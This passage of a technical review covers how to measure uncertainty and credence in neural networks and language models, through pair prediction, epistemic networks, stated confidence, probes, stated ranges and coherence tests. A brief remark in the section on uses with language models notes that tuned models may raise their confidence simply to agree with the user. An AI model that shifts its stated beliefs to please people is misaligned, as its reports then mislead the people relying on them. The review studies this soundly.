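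The mathematical guarantee for a single question is weak. For at least 95% of the questions with a given output, the true probability lies within √(*V*/0.05) of the network's, where *V* is the reported variance. For *V* = 0.081 that distance is more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. To guarantee a distance of 0.1, *V* must be no more than 0.0005, so a network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 must not go above 0.9006 after being shown a "yes". Few networks are calibrated that finely. For yes/no questions, Johnson and colleagues also show how to use a held-out set of paired answers to widen the intervals so that they remain valid even if the network is miscalibrated.

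*Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes a weaker standard, which requires only that predictions be right on average within each group of questions given the same second-order distribution. If a network reports 0.9 with no variance for some questions and 0.9 with a variance of 0.081 for others, the answer must be "yes" 90% of the time in both groups. A network that swapped the two variances would still pass, so passing does not show that the reported ignorance is accurate.

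### Images, digits of π and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair prediction on small photographs. More than fifty people had assigned each photograph to one of ten categories, and the share choosing each category served as its true probability. The comparison methods trained on the same labels but received the two labels for an image as separate examples. A harder version of the task added categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's average estimate of its squared error with the actual figure, summed over the categories.

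| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty treated as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a type of network designed to detect how far an input lies from the training data. Pair prediction with SNGP estimated the error almost exactly on both tasks and matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy on the original task. The ensemble's error estimate did not change when its actual error nearly tripled.

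Errors can cancel out in an average, so Johnson and colleagues also sorted the predictions into a hundred bins by size and compared the estimated and actual errors within each bin. The average discrepancy was 0.009 for the SNGP pair predictor and 0.039 for the ensemble. The pair predictors sometimes overfit and gave negative variances, which are impossible, so the team added a penalty to discourage this.

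In the second experiment, which used language, the team trained a transformer with 19 million parameters to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. The statement might name the digit, spell it or describe it as even. Early digits came up more often in training than later ones, so the network learned them better.

Here the probability of any one sentence may be low simply because there are many true things to say. Johnson and colleagues therefore divide a sentence's probability by its probability after the network has seen that same sentence as the first answer. If a sentence has a probability of 0.02 both times, the ratio is 1 and the low figure reflects the variety of possible replies. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, and the network was probably guessing the digit. For a calibrated pair predictor, one minus the ratio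 is an upper bound on the chance that the true process would never produce the sentence. (In the yes/no example, the ratio is 0.9/0.99, so the bound is 0.09, and the true process never answers "yes" to one question in eleven.)

The network generated 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the bound. When statements were filtered by how far the ratio was from 1, the share of false ones was similar to or lower than when they were filtered by the sentence's probability or by agreement among repeated samples. In rare cases the ratio was around 10,000, usually because the first answer was malformed. A calibrated network's ratio would never exceed 1, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to this network.

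In the third experiment, a transformer with 85 million parameters imitated experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was and never made an unsafe crossing, but the network was shown the patch's location only half the time. Plain imitation would lead it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. The network was trained on pairs of demonstrations with the patch in the same place, so seeing one path across the ice made that path more likely in the second demonstration. This shift revealed the network's ignorance of the patch's location, and a rule that rejected paths with a large shift kept only the routes around the lake.

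The experiments used small networks and tidy problems, and the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. The theorem applies only to questions from that source. A network could be second-order calibrated on them and still give badly wrong estimates of its own ignorance on a new kind of question.

### More than two answers

Predictions for two answers determine the variance of the true probability *P*, but not the rest of its distribution. If a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at first and 0.99 after one "yes", its predictions fit a group of questions in which *P* is 0.99 for 91% and zero for 9%. They fit equally well if *P* is 1 for 89% and 0.09 for 11%. A third answer distinguishes the two cases, because after two "yes" answers the probability of another is 0.99 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

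Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of answers. Their networks predict a second-order distribution for each input, and they call a network *higher-order calibrated* if that distribution matches the actual spread of true probabilities over the inputs it treats alike. A network trained on *k* answers per question can match the first *k* moments of that spread (the first is the average of *P*, the second the average of *P*²). For yes/no questions, its distance from higher-order calibration is then at most 1/√*k*, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes a hundred answers per question.

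When a network is higher-order calibrated, the aleatoric term of its entropy equals the average entropy of people's actual answers, and the epistemic term equals the average divergence of the true distributions from the network's overall prediction. In the first case above, the 0.47 bits divide into 0.07 bits of real disagreement among people and 0.40 bits of ignorance. If the second reading had stayed at 0.9, all 0.47 bits would have been disagreement.

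In their main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues started with an ordinary image classifier trained on one label per picture. They sorted pictures into a hundred groups by the classifier's top category and its confidence, then recorded how often people disagreed about the pictures in each group. Estimates of people's disagreement improved as the number of labels per picture increased, and going beyond two labels gave a significant gain. The pictures with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to their aleatoric uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, though people identified them easily.

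The experiment is weaker evidence than pair prediction of what a network knows, because the extra labels supplied the information about variance and the classifier contributed only the grouping. In pair prediction, the network itself has to learn how far the first answer should move its prediction of the second. The grouping method also needs a lot of data. To get within 0.1 of the right distribution with 95% probability, the guarantee requires about 1,000 pairs per group on yes/no questions, but about 278,000 sets of five answers with ten categories.

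### Joint-prediction benchmarks and epistemic neural networks

Earlier work had judged networks on several answers at once, for the reason Wen and colleagues' two coins illustrate. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark from random two-class problems with known true probabilities. They scored seven methods by their divergence from those probabilities, first on one prediction and then on ten together.

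| Method | Divergence, one prediction | Divergence, ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from an approximate posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A *prior function* is a fixed random function added to each ensemble member's output so that the members' predictions stay different where data are scarce. Adding it made no difference to single-prediction scores but reduced the joint divergence by a quarter. When the methods had to make a series of choices and learn from the results, their success correlated strongly with their joint scores but not significantly with their single-prediction scores. Posterior sampling scored best, but it took orders of magnitude more computation than competing methods, even on these toy problems.

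An ordinary classifier treats repeated answers as independent, so its implied variance is always zero. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, get around this by giving the network a second input, a random number or list of numbers *z* called the *epistemic index*. The probability of two answers to question *x* is an average over the index:

*p*(*y*₁, *y*₂ | *x*) = E[*p*(*y*₁ | *x*, *z*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *z*)].

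If the output is 0.9 for every *z*, a first "yes" leaves the probability of a second at 0.9. If ten of eleven equally likely values of *z* give 0.99 and the eleventh gives almost zero, a first "yes" raises the probability of a second to 0.99.

Their *epinet* is a small network that adds this input with little extra computation. It takes the main network's internal features and the index, and adds its output to the main network's scores. One part of the epinet is random and fixed, and the other learns to correct it where there are data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of a hundred networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for single images were about as good as without the epinet.

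Johnson and colleagues included an epinet in their photograph test. It underestimated the error, giving 0.015 when the actual error was 0.071 and, on the harder task, 0.087 when the actual error was 0.163. The initial spread of an epinet's outputs comes from a random component whose scale the designer chooses, and training on single answers does not directly check how large the spread should be. An epistemic index can therefore represent a network's ignorance without measuring it accurately.

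### Uses with language models

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models mainly through the epistemic index. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) adds an epinet to BERT, an early language model. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses an epinet to choose the examples the model is most unsure about, so that training can focus on them. Other researchers look for the information inside an unmodified network, as *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) does with probes.

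The largest application is to reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would choose. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) gave the reward model an epistemic index. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) developed the approach with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Several small output networks on top of one language model each estimate the reward, and their disagreement helps decide which pairs of responses to show a rater. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard training on 200,000.

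Useful estimates of ignorance are evidently practical at that size. But the tenfold saving also depends on updating the model throughout data collection and on a change to the training signal, so it doesn't measure the value of the uncertainty estimates alone. A larger model simulated the human choices, and the paper's claim of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation. The estimates concern which response a rater would like, so they provide little evidence about the model's factual beliefs.

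An experimenter could try the second-answer test on an ordinary language model by writing in the prompt that somebody else answered "yes". But without training on independent pairs, nothing makes the size of the shift in the model's probability depend on the variance of the true probability. A model tuned to be agreeable might move from 0.9 to 0.99 because it tends to agree with the user, and tuned models' confidence in an answer already depends on who is presented as having given it.

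### A second-order distribution is still precise

If a network's probability moves from 0.9 on the first answer to 0.99 on the second, the network has information that the entropy of its first answer does not capture. Its predictions for both answers can still be written in a single table of probabilities.

| | Second answer "yes" | Second answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer "yes" | 0.891 | 0.009 |
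| First answer "no" | 0.009 | 0.091 |

The table is a single probability function, so it determines an exact price for any bet on either answer or on both. As with Pearl's gambler's coin, a large variance is therefore not evidence of imprecise credence.

Pair prediction partially tests the effectively sharp believer, whose revisions must follow from the same function as its first answers. The order of independent answers doesn't matter, so "yes" then "no" must be as probable as "no" then "yes". If a network's probability of "yes" starts at 0.9 and rises to 0.99 after a "yes", it must therefore fall to 0.09 after a "no". If it fell only to 0.5, the two orders would have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.05, which no single distribution over *P* could produce. Johnson and colleagues' image networks couldn't fail this test, because the team built the symmetry into their output layer. The network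 trained on π had no such constraint. Its ratios above 1 mean that seeing an answer sometimes made the same answer less probable, which is impossible for independent answers from any second-order distribution.

### Where independent answers come from

Text from the web seldom contains two independent answers to the same question. A reply on a forum usually comes from someone who has read the earlier replies, and news sites reprint one another. This copying can make a network appear more uncertain than it is. Suppose people answer "yes" 90% of the time and the network has learned this rate, but half the training pairs consist of an answer and a copy of it. After one "yes", the best prediction for the second answer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The implied variance is 0.045, half the maximum for a mean of 0.9, when it should be zero.

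Some questions can never have a second answer. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen once per patient. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to numerical quantities and confirms that, without assumptions about the data, a network trained on single answers can estimate only its total uncertainty.

When every source agrees on a factual question, a second answer is easy to find but adds nothing. The true probability of "yes" is 0 or 1, so a calibrated network that predicts 0.9 must move to 1 after seeing a "yes", and the variance of 0.09 follows from the first prediction alone. Pairs help when answers vary through chance, differences of opinion or choice of words. Even then, they measure the network's ignorance of what people would answer. If nearly all the sources share a mistake, a network can predict their answers perfectly, with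 no variance, and be wrong about the world.

Johnson and colleagues think it may be easier for developers to collect paired answers for fine-tuning than to change a large model's architecture. The answers could also come from a larger language model, which can answer the same question independently any number of times. A smaller network trained on those answers would learn how well it can predict the larger model, but this would not measure the larger model's own ignorance.

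## Self-reports and internal probes: stated confidence, stated ranges and hidden states

Pair prediction needs a network trained for the purpose, but most researchers use a language model without further training and estimate its credence in one of four ways. Suppose the question is whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The *token probability* is the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next token. The *sample frequency* is the share of "yes" among, say, a hundred separately generated answers. The *stated confidence* is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and use the probability it returns.

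The four methods' numbers often differ by more than measurement error, which would not happen if the model had one precise credence and all four measured it.

### How far the four measures agree

Sample frequencies can be a poor measure of a model's credence even when the chance is well known. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each simulated a coin flip and a die roll five times under two versions of the prompt. Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time. If these frequencies were credences, both models would be certain that a fair coin lands heads. More plausibly, the models were choosing an answer rather than estimating a chance, which is the distinction Wagner and Abend draw.

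An answer's token probabilities depend heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, using five open models and four sets of questions. Each answer's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that longer answers weren't penalized for their length. The mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

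The prompt also changed how the token scores ranked the answers. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the token scores it was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while stated confidence scored 0.702. Stated confidence therefore looks like the better guide if the token scores come from the bare question, but the worse one if they come from the original prompt. Most of the shift appeared once the prompt asked for a short answer only, so the low scores after the bare question may partly reflect a tendency toward longer replies, which is unrelated to belief.

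Stated confidence varies with the form of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision to answer, and −0.07 between the number and the decision.

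The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but passed on 27% of these questions. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the probability of being right exceeds 2/3, so a model with a credence of 0.9 should always answer. The correlation is low partly because the stated numbers hardly vary, which may be a weakness of small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

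Ghosh and colleagues then compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe. Stated confidence had a pooled correlation of only 0.086 with the other two measures. The samples and the probe agreed moderately in most tests, but some of that agreement came from training the probe to predict how much the samples would disagree.

Stated confidence was also the least accurate predictor of which answers were right. On the 842 questions with all three measures, the mean squared error of the probabilities was 0.147 for the samples, 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence. Assigning every answer a probability of 28%, the overall accuracy rate, would give an error of 0.202.

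*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. The team altered a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer, and found no effect on the confidence it later stated. The same alterations just after the answer had a substantial effect. Stated confidence therefore seems to come from a separate assessment of the finished answer rather than from the token probabilities. If so, the two can differ without either being faulty, just as a person's confidence can change when they hear their own answer.

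### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether any such number is a credence. They claim that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that current techniques may fail to track them even if they exist.

Keeling and Street defend a literal reading of "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" by ruling out the alternatives. The sentence can't be shorthand for a claim about the next token, because it concerns a film. They also reject reading it as shorthand for a claim about a useful number that engineers can extract. Many of the scientists want models to be honest about their own confidence, and warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That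 warning makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own to report. This is a good argument about research with that aim, but it doesn't cover everyone. Kim and Kang, for example, define a confidence score as an expression of how likely an answer is to be correct, which requires no mental state. Keeling and Street do allow for exceptions.

They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour and could exist in a computer as well as in a brain. They don't count models' own reports as evidence of credences, because training on human text would produce talk of confidence whether or not the models had credences. They consider it a better argument, though still inconclusive, that credences best explain some ability, such as navigating a simulated space by text commands. Statistical patterns in language might explain the ability instead. Probes can tell true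 statements from false ones better than chance, so networks contain information about truth. But that information need not amount to belief, and even a belief-like state need not assign a number to each proposition.

Requiring a number leaves out imprecise credence. The "effectively sharp believer" standard avoids much of this dispute because it concerns only a model's behaviour.

The first doubts about technique concern settings that a user controls. *Temperature* divides every score before the softmax. With scores of 4.6 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.99 at a temperature of 1, 0.91 at a temperature of 2 and 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.5. *Top-p sampling* draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.9 the same model would answer "yes" every time. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces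 Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025), four models wrote 100,000 stories, and the sampling method accounted for an estimated 39% to 72% of the variation in how diverse each model's stories were.

Keeling and Street suggest using the settings that match training, a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. This is reasonable for a base model, whose training fitted those probabilities to text. It is less convincing after reinforcement learning, because a penalty the developer chose has already shaped the output, as in the rain example.

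Another difficulty is that a token probability is assigned to a token, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities after the question about *Fight Club*.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.70 |
| "Sure" and other synonyms of "yes" | 0.05 |
| "No" and its synonyms | 0.08 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.05 |

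Reading the credence from "yes" alone gives 0.70. Adding the synonyms gives 0.75, but then the credences in the proposition and its negation add up to only 0.83. Dividing 0.75 by that total gives 0.90. This still ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of answering "probably" with a 70% chance of answering "yes". All the figures may change again if the question begins "Is it true that". An experimenter can restrict the answers to "yes" and "no", but a model that would have answered "probably" must then give one of those answers.

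Keeling and Street also object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make credences show up reliably in sampled answers. One reply is that scientists often trust an instrument before they understand it. If several methods with different weaknesses returned the same number, the best explanation would be that they all measured the same thing. For the models tested by Ghosh and colleagues and by Kim and Kang, however, the methods disagreed, and a single method's results changed with the prompt. The reply might still succeed for other models, but someone would first have to show that the methods agree.

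### Asking for a range

All four measures return a single number, so none can reveal an imprecise credence. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for ranges. One of their examples is "Which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup?", to which "England" and "Wales" are both correct answers. They call uncertainty that comes from the question *first-order* and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *second-order*.

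The score for first-order uncertainty is the entropy of the model's betting prices. For each possible answer, the model gives the most it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if that answer is correct. The prices must add up to exactly $1, and a program repeats the prompt until they do.

The rule about the total makes sense only if exactly one answer can be right. Someone certain that England and Wales both hosted the tournament should be willing to pay up to $1 for each bet, but the prompt would make them offer $0.50 for each. The prices may be a good sign of ambiguity, but they are not credences in the separate answers. The program also rejects prices with the wrong total, so the total of the accepted prices is no evidence that the model is coherent.

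For second-order uncertainty, the prompt tells the model to give the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible probability for each answer. If the lowest probabilities add up to more than 1, the program repeats the request, as before.

The team then scores the ranges by *maximum mean imprecision* (MMI), the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. An event can be a single answer or a group of answers. For one answer, the score is simply the width of its range. For many answers there are too many groups to check, so the team uses an upper bound,

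MMI ≤ 1 − Σ *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the lower probability of answer *y*. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the lower probabilities were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bound is 0.4, which is also the width of C's range and therefore exact. It can be far too high in other cases. Suppose three functions each divide their probability evenly between two of three answers, and each leaves out a different answer. No event's probability varies by more than 0.5, but every lower probability is zero, so the bound is 1.

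Yang and colleagues also tried two variants. One collects ordinary probabilities from several models, or several runs of one model, and takes the smallest and largest as the range. In the other, the model rates how plausible each answer is, on a scale where several answers can be fully plausible at once.

Nobody knows the right amount of uncertainty for most questions, so the team built a task in which they could control it. Each example pairs a word with its coded form. The code shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. Some letters then change at random to lower case, which adds noise that more examples can't remove. GPT-5 mini had to infer the code from the examples and apply it to a new word, and the grading ignored case.

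With 80 examples in the prompt, Yang and colleagues raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 0.5. Stated uncertainty (one minus the stated confidence) and the entropy of the betting prices both rose roughly in proportion, while the stated ranges kept about the same width. They then fixed the chance at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80. With more examples, errors became rarer and the ranges narrowed, but stated uncertainty did not fall. They describe it as high and flat in their introduction but as increasing in a figure caption.

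The flat line may reflect how the model interpreted "correct". For a four-letter word at this noise level, the version in all capitals has a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. A model that took "correct" to cover upper and lower case should therefore be only about 32% confident in that version, even after learning the code perfectly. The ranges are harder to dismiss, because their width changed with the amount of evidence but hardly with the noise. Asking for a range evidently provided information that the single number didn't contain.

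The team tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on real questions, using 200 from each dataset and five repetitions. AmbigQA and MAQA mix ambiguous and clear questions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test. The betting prices identified ambiguous questions better than three other methods, including asking how likely the question was to be ambiguous. On clear questions, the team measured how well each kind of uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROC.

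| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Stated range | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gemini, MAQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, AmbigQA | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Asking for a range made almost no difference for GPT-5 but added 4 to 5 points for Gemini.

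The team also checked which decision rule best predicted the models' own answers on AmbigQA. Γ-maximin, which picks the answer with the highest lower probability, matched them most often, ahead of a Bayesian rule. This is weak evidence of imprecise credence. Dividing the lower probabilities by their total gives a single probability function with the same most probable answer, so a model with precise credences could have made the same choices.

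### Does a stated range reveal an imprecise state?

A model asked for two numbers will usually give two numbers, whatever its state. Even an agent with a precise credence could sincerely report a range. Suppose it considers every bias of an unfamiliar coin equally likely. Its credence in heads is exactly 0.5, but when asked for the smallest and largest defensible probabilities, it might give the middle 95% of its second-order distribution, which runs from 0.025 to 0.975. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the same interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. The stated range narrows with evidence, as it did in the coding task, while the credence stays precise. By contrast, a credal set that starts at 0 to 1 would never narrow under the standard rule for updating.

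The combined results of several runs of one model are even harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues treat each run as a distinct belief, but the runs may differ only because the model samples tokens at random.

Asking about events with known chances would help separate these possibilities. If asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, a model with a precise credence should give 0.5 as both ends of the range. If it gives 0.4 to 0.6, the request for a range probably created the width. An experimenter could also let the model choose between a number and a range, then record whether it chooses ranges mainly when there is little evidence.

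The ends of a range should also stay about the same when the question is reworded. If a model gives 0.6 to 0.8 under one wording and 0.2 to 0.4 under another that means the same, neither range is a stable property of the model. A reasonable standard is that rewording should move each end by much less than the width of the range. This may be hard to meet, since single stated numbers did badly when Ghosh and colleagues changed the format.

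A range should also predict later choices, since a precise credence of 0.5 and a credence of 0.2 to 0.8 call for different responses to the same bets. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence influences what models do next. Its confidence prompt offers ten labelled bands, and the top one, "almost certain", covers 0.9 to 1. That scale can't separate 0.90 from 0.999, so a test of ranges near certainty would need a finer one. An experimenter could alter a model's activations until its stated range widened, then see whether it turned down more bets. If its bets stayed the same, the range would be only a matter of wording.

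### Probes for epistemic uncertainty

Probes read a model's hidden states, so they don't require asking it about its confidence. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* used them to look for signs of ignorance. A small model may spread its probability widely both after "Vänern is the largest lake in", where the next word is a matter of fact, and after "Vänern is", which could continue in many ways. The researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth and counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the larger model was confident.

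Researchers trained a linear probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as it read Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended. They used only tokens for which this model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, so that the probe could not rely on that entropy. The probe had to predict whether a 65-billion-parameter model's entropy was close to zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best cut-off on the small model's own entropy. The same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site. When the researchers included tokens for which the large model's entropy fell between the two categories, accuracy dropped from about 85% to about 75%.

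The team acknowledges that the category in which both models are uncertain is a mixture, because it includes facts that neither model has learned. The larger model may also be confident only because it has memorised a passage.

The team also tried something close to the second-answer test, without any extra training. They gave the model the prompt with one candidate for the next word, then a marker signaling a new document, then the prompt again. They expected the model to copy the candidate if it lacked a fact but not if the text was open-ended. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this gave an AUROC of about 0.7, which dropped to 0.56 without the marker. On Pythia models, the method did little better than guessing. In some models, then, the response to a suggested answer can indicate ignorance even without training for that purpose.

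Later probes mostly predict whether an answer is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains. It also reports that activations recorded after the answer gave better calibration than earlier ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar probe reading to steer the model's stated confidence towards its internal signal of accuracy.

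Comparisons of calibration favour the probe over the model's stated confidence, because researchers fit the probe to data but leave the stated confidence unadjusted. Ghosh and colleagues found that recalibrated stated confidence had a calibration error no higher than the probe's, though the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better.

A successful probe may also pick up features of the question that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that received only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where a probe worked, this classifier did at least as well as the probe in 12 of 24 tests, including 9 of the 11 on factual recall. The probe at the best layer beat the classifier by 0.04 to 0.13 on the recall tests, so the activations probably contained information beyond the question's wording. However,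 the team kept only tests in which a probe at some layer beat the classifier, so this advantage may be less consistent than it looks.

The LLaMA probe also covers only tokens on which the small model was unsure, so it leaves out sharp outputs. A closer test would take tokens to which a small model gives a probability of 0.99 and check whether a probe of its activations can predict where a larger model disagrees. If it could, the activations would contain information about the small model's ignorance that its output lacks. But an ordinary probe returns one number per token, so it could not show whether the network represents that ignorance as a second-order distribution or as a credal set.

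## Consistency tests: whether the stated probabilities fit one probability function

A single answer of 0.99 always fits some probability function, but several answers about related claims may fit none. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to "the firm will be trading in a month" and 0.10 to "the firm will not be trading in a month". No probability function gives both numbers. Researchers can therefore check a model's stated probabilities against one another without knowing which claims are true.

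### Coherence and sure loss

Stated probabilities are *coherent* if at least one probability function gives every claim its stated value. The classic test uses bets, in the form of tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. The usual assumption is that someone whose probability for a claim is 0.6 will buy its ticket for $0.60 or less and sell it for $0.60 or more.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another when exactly one of them must happen. It will pay $1.10 for the two tickets and collect exactly $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is a *Dutch book*, and the loss is a *sure loss*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book can be made against them. (There is also a version for bets placed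 at different times, which tests how an agent revises its probabilities.)

### Buying prices and selling prices

De Finetti's theorem assumes that the agent will take either side of a bet at the same price. An agent with a credal set need not do so. Suppose it will pay at most $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and at most $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $0.70 and is certain to collect $1, so it faces no sure loss. It would face one if it also had to sell at those prices, because a trader could buy both tickets from it for $0.70 and collect $1.

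The agent's price for "no rain" also fixes its selling price for "rain". Buying a ticket on no rain for $0.40 loses $0.40 if it rains and gains $0.60 if it doesn't, and selling a ticket on rain for $0.60 has the same results. The agent therefore buys a ticket on rain for up to $0.30 and sells one for $0.60 or more, which fits a credence of 0.30 to 0.60. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) treats the gap between the two prices as the measure of imprecision. An agent with no gap has de Finetti's fair price and a precise credence, while an agent whose gap runs from $0 to $1 is completely ignorant.

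Now suppose the agent will pay $0.60 for each ticket. It would spend $1.20 to get a guaranteed $1. In effect, it buys rain at $0.60 and sells it at $0.40. No range fits these prices, because the lower end would be 0.60 and the upper end 0.40.

*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* credits Smith (1961) and Williams (1976) with extending the Dutch book argument to agents with separate buying and selling prices for each claim. Such an agent avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability function gives every claim a probability between its two prices. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, which has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy (2026) uses this condition to separate ignorance from incoherence. Wide price ranges count as honest ignorance if some probability function fits within them, but ranges of any width are incoherent if none does.

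Asking for one number hides this distinction. If the two answers have to add up to 1, the agent with a range of 0.30 to 0.60 might say 0.45 for rain and 0.55 for no rain, as an agent with a precise credence of 0.45 would. Yang and colleagues' betting prices, which had to total $1, would also hide a range. If the answers can have any total, the same agent might say 0.30 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, and a researcher who reads those as fair prices will call the agent incoherent.

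Some totals fall below 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.8-27B was asked separately whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied to an item, its first-token probabilities added up to 0.71 on average. These could be the lower probabilities of a credal set, but another result counts against that. An agent that pays $0.20 for a ticket on each of two labels should pay at least $0.40 for a ticket on "either label", which pays the same as the pair. The model gave "either" a probability 0.041 lower on average than the sum for the two labels. Part of the shortfall may be probability that went to words other than "yes" and "no".

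### Probability identities

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran an early test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other. For example, they asked how likely it was to rain on a random day in England in 2025.

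They then combined the answers into sums that probability theory requires to be zero, such as

*P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B) − *P*(A or B)

and

*P*(A) + *P*(B but not A) − *P*(A or B).

Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero. Sums with more added than subtracted terms came out positive, and the error grew with the number of extra terms. Psychologists had found the same pattern in people. Larger models made smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

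Zhu and Griffiths consider two theories from psychology, both of which posit a coherent probability underneath the incoherent answers. In one, the *Bayesian sampler*, an agent draws *N* mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior that pulls towards 0.5. If the underlying probability is θ and the prior has strength β, the average answer is

(*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β).

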